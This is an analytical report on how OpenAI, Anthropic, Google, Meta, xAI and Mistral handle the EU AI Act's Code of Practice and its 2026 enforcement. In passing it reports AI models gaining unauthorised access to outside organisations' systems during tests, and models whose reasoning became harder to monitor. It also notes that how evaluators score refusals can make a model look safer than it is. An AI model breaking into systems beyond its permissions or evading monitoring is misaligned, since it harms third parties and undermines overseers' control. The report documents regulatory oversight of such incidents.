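Google and xAI both singled out copyright, but neither explained which provisions it meant. Most of the copyright chapter's five measures put existing law into practice. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* traces the rule against bypassing technical barriers to a 2001 directive and the duty to respect opt-outs to a 2019 directive. The ban on crawling pirate sites covers only those that infringe copyright on a commercial scale. According to the chapter's text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, companies are only "encouraged" to publish a summary of their copyright policy, and none of the five measures requires them to pay for training data.

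Google's concern is most convincing on copyright opt-outs. Besides obeying robots.txt, signatories must identify and follow "other appropriate machine-readable protocols". Websites did not originally use robots.txt to reserve copyright, and Marcelin and Apraxine cite a researcher who listed six alternative standards. A developer that misses one could breach the Code, although the Code reduces this risk by pointing to protocols that standards bodies have adopted.

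Rights holders have the opposite complaint. They say robots.txt gives them too few options, but they have not agreed on a replacement. The French Ministry of Culture took credit for the ban on training on pirate sites and for the reminder that the Code does not displace copyright law. It also insisted that every use of a protected work in AI requires permission and payment. That demand goes well beyond the Code, which follows the 2019 directive in letting companies mine text and data they can lawfully access unless the owner has opted out. The copyright chapter is lenient towards developers by comparison, and the charge of "over-reach" is hard to defend.

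OpenAI did not object to the copyright chapter in either of its July 2025 statements. The closest it came was to ask the EU to consider how its rules affect the supply of AI's "raw materials, including energy and training data". This hints at the same concern that Google and xAI expressed far more strongly.

### How much new work the safety chapter demands

CSET judged that the Code's safety chapter "goes far beyond current industry practices". If the Code builds on what OpenAI and Anthropic already did, as both companies said, the chapter should have required little extra work from them.

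A company must always assess the Commission's main examples of systemic risk, including chemical and biological weapons and loss of control, and then look for others. It has to consider what a model can do, how it tends to behave and how closely people supervise it, and write scenarios of how each risk might lead to harm. It tests the model with benchmarks, with red teams that try to provoke dangerous behaviour, and with uplift studies, which measure how much the model helps a person carry out a harmful task. It uses all this to estimate how likely and severe each risk is.

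The company must then compare its estimates with measurable risk tiers it set in advance, and may release the model only if every risk is acceptable. CSET cited assessments in which almost no developer had defined an acceptable level of risk. In another review, fewer than half of the firms covered reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

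These findings describe the industry as a whole, so they do not show how much OpenAI or Anthropic had left to do. Both had already published frameworks, which put them ahead of companies that had not. But a system card mostly reports test results. Under the Code, a company must also explain to a regulator, in a confidential report, why the release is justified, and the regulator can ask for more information.

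The companies choose their own tiers, so a developer with a high tolerance for risk can still comply. But it can't quietly raise that tolerance when a finished model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. This rule will meaningfully constrain developers only if the AI Office reads the reports closely, because the public will see little of them.

Companies need to publish summaries only when a model could pose more risk than models already on the EU market, and only as far as necessary. That is less than the "public visibility" into safety practices that Anthropic called for in its statement.

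It also weakens Google's point about trade secrets, at least for this chapter. Google's worry about slower approvals is more plausible, since a company must repeat the full process before each new release and each significant update. The final text still calls for independent evaluators in some cases, although Google had opposed third-party testing in February.

Meta avoids these commitments, but CSET expects the Code to indicate how much depth and rigour regulators will want from companies that comply in other ways. CSET also doubts that developers will train separate models for different jurisdictions, given the cost, so whatever Meta does to satisfy the AI Office is likely to affect the models it releases elsewhere.

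## What the companies did as the rules became enforceable in 2026

From 2 August 2026, the Commission could demand documents from any of the six companies, test their models and fine them. By then OpenAI had published a plan for meeting the Code, Anthropic had spent months negotiating over access to its most dangerous model, and Meta had stopped giving away its best models.

### OpenAI's framework and its July statement

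In its Frontier Governance Framework, published on 28 May, OpenAI explains how its practices match the Code and a Californian law, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons (OpenAI, 2026), which correspond to the Commission's main examples of systemic risk. It also covers reports on models, security, incident response, advice from outside experts and future revisions.

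OpenAI still bases its approach on its older Preparedness Framework, and said that some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. The new document applies the relevant parts of that approach to specific legal duties. It also goes beyond the Preparedness Framework, because the Code requires OpenAI to assess harmful manipulation, and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the risks it tracked under that framework in April 2025. Signatories must also follow the frameworks they write, so the AI Office can compare OpenAI's conduct with what OpenAI promised.

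Two months later, OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) endorsed both the Code of Practice and a separate code on labelling AI-generated content. It described the Code of Practice as a framework for "transparency, safety, and security", leaving out the copyright chapter, which OpenAI also signed. The statement never mentions copyright or training data.

OpenAI said much more about labelling. It attaches metadata about an image's origin and adds a watermark in case the metadata gets lost. It is extending this work to audio and plans to cover text as standards mature. This is consistent with its position in 2022, when it suggested watermarks to the EU as an alternative to a high-risk classification.

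OpenAI's statement did not mention copyright or the company's own security incident, which it had disclosed earlier that month. The omission of copyright does not show that OpenAI was breaking the copyright rules, but the Commission asked AI companies about copyright less than four weeks later.

### Access to models that can hack

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model it said could beat most human experts at finding and exploiting security flaws. Because of that ability, Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Most of these organisations were American at first, and European officials wanted access too.

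George Osborne, the former British finance minister who leads OpenAI's work with governments, wrote to the Commission and member states offering access to the company's newest cyber-capable model. The Commission welcomed the offer on 11 May. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said officials had met Anthropic four or five times but had not yet discussed access, according to Landauro of Reuters. He said OpenAI was "proactively offering" access, whereas the Commission had "good exchanges" with Anthropic.

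LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* says that the previous week Anthropic had declined an invitation to a hearing at the European Parliament, reportedly because it came at short notice. At the hearing, Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, noted that Anthropic had signed the Code and said she hoped it would honour its commitments if it released Mythos to the public. Anthropic's caution about a dangerous model was reasonable, but it doesn't explain why American companies and a British government institute could test Mythos before any EU body.

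OpenAI's offer also served its own interests. A month earlier the Commission had said that ChatGPT should face the EU's rules for very large search engines, and Osborne's programme exists to win governments as partners. The Commission had not decided who would use the model. Regnier named ENISA (the EU's cybersecurity agency), the AI Office and the Commission's technology department as possibilities, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*.

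Anthropic made its own offer after meeting the Commission in San Francisco on 29 May. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) described a plan for ENISA to join Project Glasswing. This was still only an offer, and an ENISA official confirmed that the agency did not have active access, according to Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model*. The two sides first had to agree how ENISA would keep Mythos secure. They also had to agree how much access Anthropic would have to EU systems when European bodies used Mythos, according to heise online's *Anthropic opens Mythos*, which cited the Financial Times.

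In mid-June Anthropic said that the US Department of Commerce had ordered it to suspend Mythos 5 and a more restricted version, Fable 5, on national security grounds. The order barred all foreign nationals from using the models, so Anthropic switched them off worldwide. Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, responded that Europe was "an economic opportunity, not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). The US government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, though Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations, according to Techzine's *EU cybersecurity agency gains access to Mythos 5 after a 3-month delay*.

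On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's model reached the agency within about a week of its release on 3 September. Anthropic's model reached it five months after the model was first announced, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. ENISA did not receive the newer Mythos 5.1 and is allowed to use Mythos 5 only for defensive work.

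OpenAI was clearly quicker to give ENISA access, although the American order accounts for part of Anthropic's delay. The episode is weaker evidence about compliance with the AI Act, because ENISA got both models by agreement and it is the Commission that can demand access for an evaluation. Under the Code, a company's main report on a model is due only when it puts that model on the EU market, and Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public.

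### The summer's incidents and the first information requests

In July OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during tests. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) also names Meta's models among those involved in recent hacking incidents.

Officials said on 31 July that OpenAI and Anthropic had both told the Commission about their incidents before making them public, Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. The officials expected more information from both companies and left open whether they would follow up formally. They mentioned only these two companies, and it is not publicly known whether Meta also briefed the Commission.

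Critics outside the talks saw little of this. The European Digital SME Alliance called Europe's response to the OpenAI incident "silence" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Soares also reported a letter in which researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, expected the first three to six months to "set the tone for years".

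The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. More than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received questions, mostly on safety and copyright, according to AFP's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Virkkunen confirmed the requests to Euractiv that week, as did a Commission spokesman on 26 August.

Some accounts treat all of these as one batch, but there seem to have been two. Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which summarises Euractiv's interview, separates security questions for selected developers of the most advanced models from copyright questions for the 30 or more companies. The security questions asked:

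- how a developer protects its models and the buildings and hardware that hold them, including against theft by other AI systems;
- how much access it gives outside evaluators, and what it does about their safety recommendations;
- how it monitors the use of a model after release.

The copyright questions covered compliance with EU copyright law and the public summary of training content.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model makers in the EU, wrote that the AI Office had been "very cooperative" before August. He wrote that it now expected companies to have checked whether their models carried systemic risk, drafted their documentation and appointed a representative. It also expected them to have signed the Code or to be complying with its three chapters "another way". The Office therefore did not treat refusing to sign as a breach in itself, but a company that had refused needed an alternative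 ready.

Outsiders cannot tell whether signatories got easier treatment. The Commission has not named the companies that received its requests, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Mistral did not reply to Euractiv's questions before it published. Virkkunen said the Commission did not send the security requests to some developers because it had already been in close dialogue with them. Signatories were probably more likely to be in such a dialogue, and so would have received fewer questions. However, the known differences in treatment depended on a model's risk and the company's earlier contact with the Commission, not on whether the company had signed.

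The AI Office has few people for this work, so it depends heavily on what companies tell it. It has also opened channels for complaints, whistleblowers and firms that build on the models. A Commission official told Soares that the office had 145 staff, including 34 on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. The Commission has asked for 38 more staff, subject to the 2027 budget.

### Further questions for OpenAI and Anthropic

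Although OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the Code, by 9 October the Commission had demanded information from them about the summer's incidents, according to dpa-AFX's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). The AI Office had judged the documents the two companies volunteered to be insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of Euronews' reporting.

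In November the Commission pressed both companies for more detail, asking how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how each company had changed its risk assessment, security and safety practices as a result, according to a summary of reporting by the news site Rapporteur in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). These questions may overlap with the October ones. The Commission also asked about reports that the newest models are becoming harder to monitor. In September OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra despite reporting that monitoring the model's reasoning had become less reliable.

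On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and might open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies, according to The Next Web's *EU readies OpenAI and Anthropic probes over agent hacks, Bloomberg reports* (2026).

Any case would have to address the Act's exemption for research. Bertuzzi (2026), in *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, asked whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, given that exemption. The Commission could answer that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal research, and the Act's duty to reduce systemic risks does extend to a model's development. But the exemption applies to work on a model before it goes on the market, so the Commission's position is much stronger for any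 models that were already on sale.

### How Meta and xAI comply without the full Code

Meta published a safety framework in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the Code. xAI published the final version of its own framework in August 2025, just after it signed the Code's safety chapter. The first version of Meta's framework focused on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons. To match the Code, Meta would also need to show how it handles harmful manipulation and loss of control.

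Neither company's case to the AI Office is public. The training-content summary is the easiest part for outsiders to check, because every model maker must publish one. That duty already applies to models released since August 2025, including all of Meta's Muse models, the first of which came out in April 2026.

Meta's choices about those models have weakened its February 2025 complaint that the draft Code created hurdles for Western open-source AI. It kept the weights of the first Muse Spark closed. By September it planned to release the weights of version 1.2 and had not decided about 1.3, according to *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). It released Muse Wonder, its most capable model, on 12 October without saying whether it would publish the weights. It did publish the weights of a much smaller model with 30 billion parameters.

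This decision determines what Meta owes under the Act only for smaller models, though Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, made the claim without that limit. If Muse Wonder carries systemic risk, as a model of its class very likely does, publishing the weights would not exempt Meta from the documentation duties and would make a recall order harder to obey. The 30-billion-parameter model may well be exempt from those duties if its licence is open enough, because on the usual rule of thumb Meta would have had to train it on about 56 trillion tokens to reach the 10^25 threshold.

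### Safety standards and lobbying on the Omnibus

Among the companies that signed the whole Code, Anthropic has had its Responsible Scaling Policy since 2023, and Google DeepMind has had a Frontier Safety Framework since 2024. Mistral would need a framework only for a model with systemic risk, and even then the Code would not require it to publish the whole document.

In September Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards, and leading developers also sought more coordination on the pace of development, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. In July 2025 Anthropic had already asked for flexible standards and a role for the Frontier Model Forum. Developers know the most about how to test these systems. But the AI Office already judges companies largely against limits they set for themselves, and industry-led standards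 could give them a say in the tests as well.

Martino Lena's *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* (2026) showed how much discretion companies already have. When GPT-6 Astra refused a request during a test of its abilities, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. This was cautious, but another developer could count a refusal as a failure and make its model look safer. Lena proposed that the AI Office keep a public list of such decisions, so that companies have to explain each one and regulators can compare them.

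Her other example was Anthropic, which did not give Britain's AI Security Institute access to Mythos 5.1 before release. A few days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators. Anthropic was free to make both decisions itself. Uuk reported that several campaign groups, two MEPs and researchers including Stuart Russell have asked EU leaders for a firmer arrangement, in which the EU could verify for itself what companies report about their computing power and test results.

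During negotiations on the Digital Omnibus, industry asked for more time on the general-purpose rules and lawmakers refused, according to IP and Legal Filings' *The EU Digital Omnibus Agreement and AI Act Article 53*. In July 2025, Google, Meta and Mistral had all called for a delay, but it is unclear which of the six companies pressed for one during the Omnibus negotiations. The spending they declare in the EU's Transparency Register would not show this, because companies report a single annual figure for all their EU lobbying.
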